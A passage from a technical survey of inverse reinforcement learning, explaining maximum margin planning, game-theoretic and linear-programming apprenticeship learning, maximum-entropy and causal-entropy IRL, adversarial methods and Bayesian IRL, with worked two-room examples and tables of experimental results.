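The loss L(π) measures how far π departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the states it visits that the teacher did not. The demonstration must outscore each other policy by a margin that grows with that policy's loss. The slack ζ allows violations of this margin, with a penalty set by C, because there may be no weights that make the teacher exactly optimal. The all-zero reward, which satisfied every condition in the 2000 formulation, falls short of the required margin for every policy with a positive loss.

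Suppose the two-room example has a single feature, with weight α, that is 1 for "move" and 0 for "stay", and the loss is 1 for each discounted step on which the agent stays. A policy with m discounted moves has a loss of 10 − m, so the constraint without slack is 10α ≥ αm + 10 − m, which holds for every m exactly when α is at least 1. The smallest such weight is 1, which matches the true reward. A loss of 5 per stay would give a weight of 5, so the learner's choice of loss determines the scale of the learned reward.

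The constraint must hold for every policy, but it is enough to check the one that maximises the right-hand side. Ratliff and colleagues find that policy by running an ordinary route planner on the current reward plus the loss. They then shift the weights towards the features of the teacher's path and away from those of the planner's path, and repeat.

In one experiment the features came from the colours in a satellite image. After training on one example path that followed a road, the planner kept to roads in a new part of the map. After training on a path that stayed under trees, it chose routes under trees. A second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next step was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time but produced poor routes. Costs fitted to hand-labelled terrain also gave worse routes than maximum margin planning, even though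 the person labelling had already seen the cost maps it produced.

This method uses the varied evidence that transfer requires, because one set of weights has to work on several maps with different starts and goals. But Ratliff and colleagues treat the weights as a way to predict routes, and take no position on whether the teacher has a true reward.

### Doing better than the expert

An apprentice that matches a bad driver's feature counts drives badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling by assuming that the learner knows the sign of each weight. The designer writes every feature so that more of it is never worse, and the weights α are then non-negative and add up to 1. The apprentice picks a mixture of policies ψ, an imaginary opponent picks the worst weights for it, and the apprentice looks for the mixture that achieves

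v* = max over ψ, min over α, of α·(μ(ψ) − μ_E)

Copying the expert would guarantee 0, so v* is never negative. If some policy has a higher count of every feature than the expert, v* is positive and the apprentice does better than the expert under every permitted reward.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. In every round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then lowers the weights most on the features where that policy does best relative to the expert. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis.

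Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator. Both versions learned to drive fast from a fast driver who had 1.1 collisions per second, but the projection version also had 1.1 collisions per second, while the game version had 0.5. When the expert drove slowly and aimed for cars and grass, the projection version learned to do the same, while the game version learned to drive at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road. The game version found the same safe policy with no expert, so the policy it learned from the slow driver seems to have come mostly from the designer's knowledge of what is good.

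That knowledge can be wrong. Suppose the designer of the two-room apprentice assumes that being in B is good and that staying put is good, because moving takes effort. The policy "move once, then stay" spends 9 discounted steps in B and stays put for 9, while the expert spends 4.74 in B and never stays put. The policy therefore beats the expert by at least 4.26 under every permitted reward. But if the expert enjoys moving, the apprentice earns 1 and the expert 10. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature makes v* zero, and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

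### One linear program

The methods so far solve a planning problem in every round. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with a single linear program. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Non-negative numbers x(s,a) are the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

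Σₐ x(s,a) = P₀(s) + γ Σ T(s|s',a') x(s',a')

where P₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum runs over all s' and a'. The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts the ways to get there. Feature expectations are linear in x, so the program can maximise the apprentice's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature, which is v* again. The features may depend on actions.

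The solution gives a single policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/Σₐ x(s,a). The same formula converts any mixture into one policy with equal value. In the two rooms, the 47:53 mixture becomes a policy that moves with probability 0.1 in A and always stays in B, which still makes only 0.53 discounted moves.

On a 256×256 grid, the linear program took 589 seconds to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value, and the fastest form of the game algorithm took 1,470. On a 48×48 grid with 2,304 features, the times were 11 and 1,128 seconds. The linear program did worse than the game algorithm when the expert was poor. When the expert cared only about speed and the true weights were random, the expert scored 8.25 on average, the linear program 8.84 and the game algorithm 9.83. Both algorithms have the same guarantee, but when many policies beat the expert, the linear program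 tends to pick a worse one than the game algorithm does.

### Recent work

Some later methods match features without an explicit reward. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict "successor features", the discounted feature totals that follow from each state and action. The difference between the expert's totals and the agent's serves as the reward weights, much as in the projection version, but the agent adjusts its policy gradually instead of solving a full planning problem each round. The method also learns the features themselves. On ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions, it scored 16 per cent higher on average than its competitors, two of which had the actions. However, features of the state alone can still lead to the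 two-room failure, and Jain and colleagues note that rewards on actions would require action labels.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) optimises occupancy measures directly, and imitation is one of several possible objectives. In its imitation test, the agent learns to spread its final positions in the shape of a heart, as the expert does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) argues that matching feature counts makes it unnecessary to recover the true weights, since the policy performs comparably to the expert even if the recovered reward is wrong.

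A learner who does want the reward has to add information. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from a rough guess R̂ of the reward for each state and action. Stated for rewards instead of their costs, they minimise

η‖R − R̂‖² + (value of the best policy under R − value of the expert's policy under R)

The first term keeps R near the guess, and the second keeps the expert close to optimal. With η = 0 the problem reduces to apprenticeship learning, which picks an arbitrary member of the feasible set if the expert is optimal. In a grid test, small positive values of η brought the learned costs closer to the true ones while the policy hardly changed.

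Their inventory example shows where the information comes from. A shopkeeper orders too little stock because it overestimates the cost of storage, and the learner combines its orders with a separate guess:

| | Cost per unit ordered | Storage cost per unit | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Shopkeeper's beliefs | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Learner's guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Recovered values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

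The order cost moved towards its true value. The sale price barely moved from the guess, and the storage cost moved slightly further from its true value, to more than four times that value. The learned ordering policy still matched the optimal one at every stock level except the five highest, where it ordered one or two units.

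## Maximum-entropy methods

In the two-room example, feature matching could not distinguish the expert's policy from the 47:53 mixture. The same problem arises with a complete list of features if the expert makes mistakes. In that case, usually no optimal policy matches the expert's feature counts, but many mixtures of policies do.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity with a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957: among all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, choose the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P over trajectories τ is

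−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

The entropy of P is largest when P spreads its probability evenly. The maximum-entropy distribution therefore gives some trajectories more probability than others only as far as the feature counts require.

### Probability proportional to exp(reward)

Let f(τ) be the sum of the features φ(s,a) along a trajectory. There is no discounting here, because each trajectory ends at a destination. In an environment without randomness, the learner maximises the entropy of P under two constraints: the average of f(τ) must equal the expert's counts μ_E, and the probabilities must add up to 1. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers α for the first constraint and a multiplier ν for the second, setting the derivative for each P(τ) to zero gives

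−log P(τ) − 1 + α·f(τ) + ν = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(α·f(τ)) / Z(α), with Z(α) = Σ exp(α·f(τ))

The quantity α·f(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ when the features have weights α, so the multipliers are also the reward weights. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and a trajectory whose reward is 1 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

To find α, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the expert's trajectories:

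L(α) = α·μ_E − log Z(α)

The derivative of log Z is the average of f(τ) under P, the feature expectation μ_π of the model's own behaviour. The gradient is therefore

∇L = μ_E − μ_π

If the expert makes fewer left turns than the model, the weight on left turns goes down. L is concave, so gradient ascent finds the global maximum. At that maximum, the expert's counts equal the model's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the policy's value applies.

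The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute μ_π without listing them. For each state, a backward pass from the destination sums exp(reward) over all the ways to continue. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass from the origin then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

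### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The method's first test used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions. Each route had 22 feature counts, covering road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, noisy or circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

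They compared their model with a planner that picks the fastest route, with maximum margin planning, and with an "action-based" model from early Bayesian work. The action-based model chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Routes at least 90% correct | Average log-probability |
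|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The improvements are statistically significant, but the lead over the action-based model is only about one percentage point of distance. The gap in log-probability looks larger, though part of it may arise because the maximum-entropy model was fitted over a limited class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

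The two probabilistic models differ in how they treat branching. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider the equal split an advantage, since equal rewards should mean equal probabilities. Their argument is less convincing if the two overlapping routes differ only in the last block, because a driver may well think of them as one route.

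### A safe action and a risky one

Roads lead where the map shows, but in many environments the same action can have different results. For these cases, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities:

P(τ) ∝ exp(α·f(τ)) Π T(s'|s,a)

The product runs over the steps of the trajectory. This is an approximation, which Ziebart and colleagues justify by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

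The approximation can fail badly. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives +3 or −3 with equal probability, for an average of 0. The safe trajectory has weight e¹ ≈ 2.72, and the two risky trajectories have weights ½e³ ≈ 10.04 and ½e⁻³ ≈ 0.02. The risky action therefore gets a probability of 10.07/12.79, or about 79 per cent, although its average reward is lower.

The formula also implies that the gamble succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent. It treats the outcome as something the agent can choose, with a penalty for choosing an unlikely one. A win has a reward of 3 and a probability of ½, so the formula values it at 3 + log ½ ≈ 2.31, which is still more than the reward for the safe action. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a similar example, in which an agent accepts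 an even chance of losing 100 to gain 1.

The error makes a learner infer the wrong reward. Suppose an expert takes the risky action 27 per cent of the time. If the reward is the payoff times an unknown weight, no weight fits, because this formula never gives the risky action a probability below about 49 per cent. If the learner instead knows the payoffs and can add a reward for the action itself, it assigns −2.31 to the risky action. The expert then appears to dislike gambling, although it is only responding to the average payoffs.

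### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this error by changing which entropy the learner maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the unpredictability of the environment. Causal entropy counts only the agent's choices, each given what the agent knows at the time:

H(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

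The discount factor follows Gleave and Toyer's version. An agent then gets no bonus for heading towards parts of the environment where outcomes are random, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains.

The learner maximises H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E. With multipliers α, this means finding the policy that maximises

H(π) + α·(μ(π) − μ_E)

For fixed α, the term α·μ_E is constant, which leaves the reward α·φ(s,a) plus the entropy of the agent's choices. This is the objective of a soft-optimal expert with temperature λ = 1.

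The best policy follows from looking at one state at a time. For a general λ, the agent in state s chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σₐ p(a) [Q(s,a) − λ log p(a)]

where Q(s,a) includes the value of continuing from the next state. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, makes p(a) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Substituting this back gives the maximum. The results are the soft Bellman equations:

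Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

These equations differ from the ordinary equations for an optimal policy only in the second line, which replaces the highest Q-value with a smooth approximation. With k actions, V(s) exceeds the highest Q-value by at most λ log k, so the expert becomes optimal in the usual sense as λ approaches zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that each application of the equations multiplies the error by at most γ, so they have a single solution. They need no adjustment for action-dependent rewards, because R(s,a) appears directly in the equation for Q.

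In the safe and risky example, the Q-values are the average payoffs, 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one. At λ = 1, the risky action has probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent.

In the two rooms, suppose the expert gets 1 for each move and 0 for staying. Both rooms have the same value V, so moving is better by exactly 1, and the expert moves with probability e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent. If a learner instead observes an expert moving on 90 per cent of steps, and assumes that moving has the same reward α in both rooms and staying has none, it can infer that α = log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. The frequency of mistakes determines the scale of the reward, which the 2000 formulation had to fix with the arbitrary bound Rmax. Doubling both the reward and λ leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the scale is still relative to λ. Potential shaping also leaves the behaviour unchanged.

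No finite α fits an expert who never stays, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action nonzero probability. With only the features "in A" and "in B", the method finds a misleading reward for this expert. The maximum-entropy policy goes to B with probability 10/19 from either room, and it matches the expert's counts with about half as many moves. The inferred reward is only 0.12 higher in B than in A, so the expert appears almost indifferent between the rooms.

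Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on pursuit games with three agents on a 4×4 grid, where attempted moves often fail. It predicted the agents' actions consistently better than a model that weights trajectories by their transition probabilities. They also applied it to partially observed problems by conditioning each action on the observations so far. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the approach to very large populations of interacting agents.

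### The same answer from maximum likelihood

A learner could arrive at the same method without mentioning entropy. It would assume that the expert is soft-optimal and look for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. At λ = 1, the log-probability of an action is

log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s)

Discount this by γᵗ and add it up along a trajectory. On average, the term γV(s') from each step cancels the term −V(s) from the next, and only the first −V survives:

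L = E_expert[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ)] − V(s₀)

For a reward α·φ(s,a), the first term of L is α·μ_E. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient of V(s₀) is μ_π, so the gradient of L is μ_E − μ_π, as before. The learner solves the soft Bellman equations for the current α, computes μ_π, takes a small step along the gradient and repeats.

In this form the reward need not be linear. If R is a neural network, the learner replaces φ in the gradient with the derivatives of R with respect to the network's parameters. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching argument then no longer holds, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

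Assuming random mistakes also helps with imperfect demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues generated five noisy recordings of attempts to hover a simulated helicopter, with a quadratic cost on its state and controls. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made behaviour like the recordings optimal. The optimal controller for the cost learned by maximum causal entropy performed better than the recordings under the true cost, and for quadratic costs it can never do worse than them.

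Economists had used the same model since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". In their version, the agent adds a random shock to each action's value and always takes the action with the highest total. Only the agent sees the shocks. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, both versions give the same Q-values and the same policy. Records of states and actions therefore can't show whether an expert's behaviour varies because of mistakes, a taste for variety or reasons that the learner can't see.

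### Unknown transitions

Computing μ_π requires knowing the transition probabilities and solving a new planning problem at every gradient step. This is impractical for a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects, where the transition probabilities are unknown and the state space is large. Later methods therefore estimate μ_π from sampled trajectories.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use trajectories from a fixed sampling policy, such as one that acts at random, and reweight them. If the sampling distribution is q, the estimate is

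μ_π ≈ Σ w(τ) f(τ) / Σ w(τ), with w(τ) = P(τ)/q(τ)

The transition probabilities appear in both P and q, so they cancel. Only exp(α·f(τ)) and the sampling policy's action probabilities remain, and the learner knows both. The features can describe actions, and the weights define an explicit reward. The method learned good policies from few demonstrations on simulated car racing, a grid and ball-in-a-cup.

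The cancellation works because P is the 2008 trajectory formula, so the method shares that formula's bias towards risky actions. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) derives both methods from a single principle, minimising the divergence from a reference distribution instead of maximising entropy. In practice, random behaviour also seldom produces good trajectories. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts, so the estimate depends on a handful of samples.

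Guided cost learning improves the sampling policy as it goes along. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, represent the cost (a negative reward) as a neural network that takes the state and the action as inputs. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the new trajectories to the collection.
2. Update the cost network, using the demonstrations and the reweighted collection.
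3. Improve the policy for the new cost, using simple local models of the dynamics fitted to the latest trajectories.

The policy doesn't have to be optimal at any stage, because the weights correct for the difference. When each update uses only a few trajectories, the samples must also include the demonstrations. Otherwise the network can lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit, since the samples contain no similar trajectory to counteract this. The method handled real robot tasks, such as placing a dish in a rack, with no hand-designed features. It produces an explicit cost for states and actions, but for complicated tasks with few demonstrations, this cost may be accurate only near the trajectories the robot has tried. In that case, Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the learned policy instead.

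### Adversarial methods

Ho and Ermon put further emphasis on the policy in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016). They proved that, when the reward can be any function of state and action, maximum-causal-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. The reward serves only as a set of Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match, so a learner that needs only the policy can match occupancy measures directly.

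GAIL does this with two neural networks. A discriminator D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and a policy tries to produce pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator is trained to maximise

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

while the policy is trained to make this small and keep its own entropy high. As *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the result, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between its occupancy measure and the expert's.

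The discriminator depends on actions, but it doesn't provide a usable reward. For a given policy, the best discriminator's output for each state-action pair is the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's frequencies. Once the policy matches the expert, this output is ½ everywhere, so an agent trained on it afterwards would have no reason to prefer any action.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu, Luo and Levine, gives the discriminator a form from which the learner can read off a reward. Gleave and Toyer write it as

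D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here f is a neural network and π is the current policy, whose action probabilities the learner knows. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It adjusts f so that D separates the expert's pairs from the policy's, and then improves the policy with the reward

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The term −log π(a|s) is an entropy bonus, so the policy moves towards soft-optimal behaviour for the reward f. If training converges, D is again ½ everywhere, but here this implies f(s,a) = log π(a|s), which is the soft advantage Q(s,a) − V(s) of the expert's true reward.

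For the two-room expert who gets 1 per move, f is log 0.73 ≈ −0.31 for moving and log 0.27 ≈ −1.31 for staying, which correctly differ by 1. But in general the advantage also includes the value of the next state, which explains why it transferred poorly in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The full version of AIRL separates out a shaping term to try to leave a state-only reward that transfers. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the method's theoretical results hold only when transitions are deterministic.

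### Learning the reward and the policy together

Zeng and colleagues returned in 2022 to maximum likelihood with an explicit reward network, whose input can be the state alone or the state and action. Each iteration of their algorithm improves the policy by one step of the soft Bellman equations, rather than solving a full planning problem for the current reward. It then samples one trajectory from the policy and one from the expert, and updates the reward parameters using the difference between the reward gradients along the two trajectories. The reward changes slowly enough that the policy stays close to optimal for it.

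They prove that the policy's error and the squared gradient, each averaged over K rounds, fall in proportion to 1/√K. For a linear reward, the algorithm therefore approaches the global optimum, which is also the solution of the maximum-entropy problem. For a neural-network reward, the proof guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a poor solution.

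The main test used simulated robots with one expert trajectory per task. The scores are averages over six runs. IQ-Learn learns the soft Q function directly, then derives a reward from it. Its scores for Ant and Humanoid come from the original IQ-Learn paper.

| Robot | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Maximum likelihood, R(s) | Maximum likelihood, R(s,a) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
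| Half-Cheetah | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Letting the reward depend on actions helped on three robots and hurt on two, so the results in the table don't clearly favor either form of reward for imitation.

These scores are also weak evidence about the rewards. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that Hopper, a one-legged robot, appears competent when it gets the same positive reward at every step until it falls over. They warn that some software accidentally builds in such a reward because it gives the end of a run a value of zero while the network's design keeps all other rewards positive. They recommend tests in which every run has the same length.

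A transfer test is more informative. Zeng and colleagues learned rewards from a four-legged robot and used them to train a disabled version of it. An agent trained on the true reward scored 320. Agents trained on learned rewards scored 188 with the state-only maximum-likelihood method, 130 with AIRL and −1 with IQ-Learn, so even the best reached less than 60 per cent of the true-reward score. The test did not include the state-action version.

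In large applications, researchers have mostly judged these methods by how well they predict behavior. Transport researchers, for instance, adapted AIRL to route choice using GPS records from taxis in Shanghai. Their neural reward depends on the road, the turn and the circumstances of the trip, and they report better predictions of drivers' routes. As in the Pittsburgh study, the true reward is unknown, so the result supports using the model to predict routes but doesn't establish whether the learned reward reflects what drivers want.

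### How much data is enough?

Until recently, guarantees for IRL implied that the error of the learned behaviour shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n expert trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/n for maximum causal entropy IRL with a linear reward on states and actions, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as much data rather than a hundred times.

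The rate applies to two quantities. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, here between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. If no reward in the chosen class fits the expert exactly, the divergence approaches a level comparable to the best the class can achieve. The other is the squared error in the reward weights, which counts an error more heavily the more it affects behaviour. The proof assumes that every change in the weights changes behaviour at least slightly.

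For d features and no random transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that no method can reduce the squared weight error faster than about λd/n. Directly copying the expert's policy achieves the same rate when d numbers are enough to describe the policy. Inferring a reward therefore needs less data than copying when the reward is simpler than the policy it leads to, as with a driver who has a few preferences about roads but takes thousands of different routes.

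When transitions are random, matching feature counts and maximising the likelihood of the actions are no longer equivalent on a finite sample. Suppose an expert chooses between the safe and risky actions 100 times. It takes the safe one 73 times and the risky one 27 times, and happens to win 16 of the 27 gambles, so its average payoff is 0.88. To match this average, a model has to choose the safe action 88 per cent of the time, which requires a payoff weight of 1.99. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices and gives log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true weight of 1.

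Feature matching infers too strong a preference when the expert gets lucky. With more data, the luck averages out and the estimates from feature matching and maximum likelihood converge. Feature matching remains a convex problem under random transitions, but maximum likelihood in general does not, so a search for the maximum-likelihood reward can get stuck at a worse one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can use data from random transitions as efficiently as possible and still be practical to compute.

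## Bayesian methods

Maximum-entropy methods return a single reward, even when a short record of behaviour could have come from experts with quite different aims. Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward a probability instead. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the approach. The learner starts with a prior P(R), its beliefs about the reward before it observes the expert, and updates them by Bayes' rule:

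P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R)

Here D is the record of states and actions, P(D|R) is the likelihood (the probability of that record if the reward is R), and P(R|D) is the posterior. The likelihood makes better actions exponentially more probable:

P(D|R) = Π [exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s,a'))]

The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and the sum runs over all actions a' available in s. This is the action-based model from the taxi study, using the optimal policy's Q function, Q\*, and adding a weight β for how reliably the expert picks good actions. The expert acts at random when β = 0 and approaches optimal behaviour as β grows. The model differs from that of a soft-optimal expert with temperature 1/β only in assuming that the expert acts optimally after the current step.

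Each pair contributes its own factor to the likelihood, so the data can be partial demonstrations or isolated decisions. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes this advantage.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the learner knows only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states probably have rewards near zero. They suggest a Beta prior, which favours very high and very low rewards, for a task with a few valuable goals. They use state-only rewards because behaviour usually carries little information about the value of individual actions and they wanted to avoid overfitting, but the formulas work equally well for action-dependent rewards R(s,a).

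### Two hypotheses about the two rooms

Suppose that β = 1 and that the learner considers only two reward functions for the two-room expert. One gives a reward of 1 for being in B, and the other gives a reward of 1 for moving. Each has a prior probability of 50 per cent.

If the reward is 1 for being in B, moving out of A has a value of 9 and staying there has a value of 8.1. The expert therefore moves with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or about 0.711. In B, moving is worse than staying by 0.9, so the expert moves with probability 0.289. If the reward is instead 1 for moving, moving is better than staying by 1 in either room, and the expert moves with probability 0.731.

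| Record, starting in A | Being in B pays 1 | Moving pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Move | 49% | 51% |
| Move, move | 28% | 72% |
| Move, move, move, move | 13% | 87% |
| Move, stay | 72% | 28% |

The first move is almost uninformative, because it is likely under both hypotheses. The move out of B is a mistake under one hypothesis and the best action under the other, so it shifts the probabilities considerably, by an amount that depends on β. With β = 5, two moves would reduce the probability that being in B is rewarded to about 1 per cent, because such a reliable expert would hardly ever leave B by mistake.

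### From a posterior to a policy

A learner that needs a single reward estimate has to choose how to penalise errors. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, and the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner choosing a policy can replace the posterior over rewards with its mean. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, V = (I − γTπ)⁻¹Rπ, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The learner can therefore solve one ordinary MDP with the mean reward. The resulting policy has the highest expected value, and so the smallest expected shortfall from the unknown optimum.

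With both hypotheses at 50 per cent, the mean reward is 0 for staying in A, 0.5 for leaving A, 0.5 for staying in B and 1 for leaving B. The best policy is to move at every step. Starting from A, it earns 4.74 if being in B is rewarded and 10 if moving is rewarded, an average of 7.37. Moving once and then staying earns 9 and 1 in the same two cases, an average of 5. The learner should stay in B only when the probability that moving is rewarded drops below about 32 per cent, as it does after the record "move, stay".

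### PolicyWalk

There is generally no formula for the posterior mean, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it from samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of possible reward vectors:

1. Start with a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the new reward, and update the policy if it isn't.
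4. Move to the new reward with probability min(1, P(new|D)/P(current|D)), and otherwise stay put. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Step 4 uses only a ratio of posterior probabilities, so the unknown constant in Bayes' rule cancels. Neighbouring rewards usually have similar optimal policies, so most updates in step 3 are quick.

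Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the walk gets close to the posterior in about N² steps for N states if the bound on the rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/N. At a fixed β, rewards this small imply an expert who acts almost at random. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover reliable experts in large environments, although Ramachandran and Amir consider the shrinking bound harmless because the learner can rescale the rewards afterwards.

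The experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One type of expert learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of the 2000 algorithm and led to better policies. Both experts were imperfect, which gave an advantage to a method that allows for mistakes.

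Another test used adventure games, in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards and traps. A prior that linked the rewards of similar states did significantly better than uniform or Gaussian priors.

### Earlier methods as most probable rewards

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the reward at which the posterior is highest. Ramachandran and Amir show that the algorithm from 2000 for a fully known optimal policy computes this estimate under a Laplacian prior. The logarithm of that prior is a constant minus a multiple of ‖R‖₁, and this multiple is the algorithm's sparsity penalty.

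*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this result to several other methods. Choi and Kim write the likelihood as exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the expert's recorded behavior, so that each method corresponds to a choice of f and a prior. One of these methods is Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching, which fits a smooth policy to the expert's action frequencies.

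| Method | Measure of fit f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory algorithm of 2000 | Expert's value minus the best policy's value under R | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without the loss | The same gap, linear or squared | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game | Smallest advantage over the expert on any feature, for the best policy under R | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared differences in action frequencies | Uniform |
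| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

The table lists each method's assumptions about rewards separately from its measure of fit, so a learner can change one without changing the other. This separation doesn't make every method fully Bayesian. For example, the value gap in the first row doesn't model how an expert chooses actions, and an all-zero reward gives a gap of zero, the best possible score.

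Choi and Kim also argue that the MAP estimate is better than the posterior mean. In their example, five states form a chain with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, while the other returns to the left end. The expert always chooses the first action. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the second action at the left end, whereas the optimal policy for the MAP estimate matches the expert's in every state.

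This is consistent with the theorem about the mean, which concerns average performance over all the rewards in the posterior and doesn't guarantee reproducing the expert's actions. A learner who is sure that the expert is optimal should build that into the likelihood.

In a test on a 24×24 grid with 36 reward weights, Choi and Kim compared the two estimates using the likelihood from 2007:

| Estimate | Prior | Error in the weights | Value lost by the policy |
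|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Mean | True Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| MAP | True Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |

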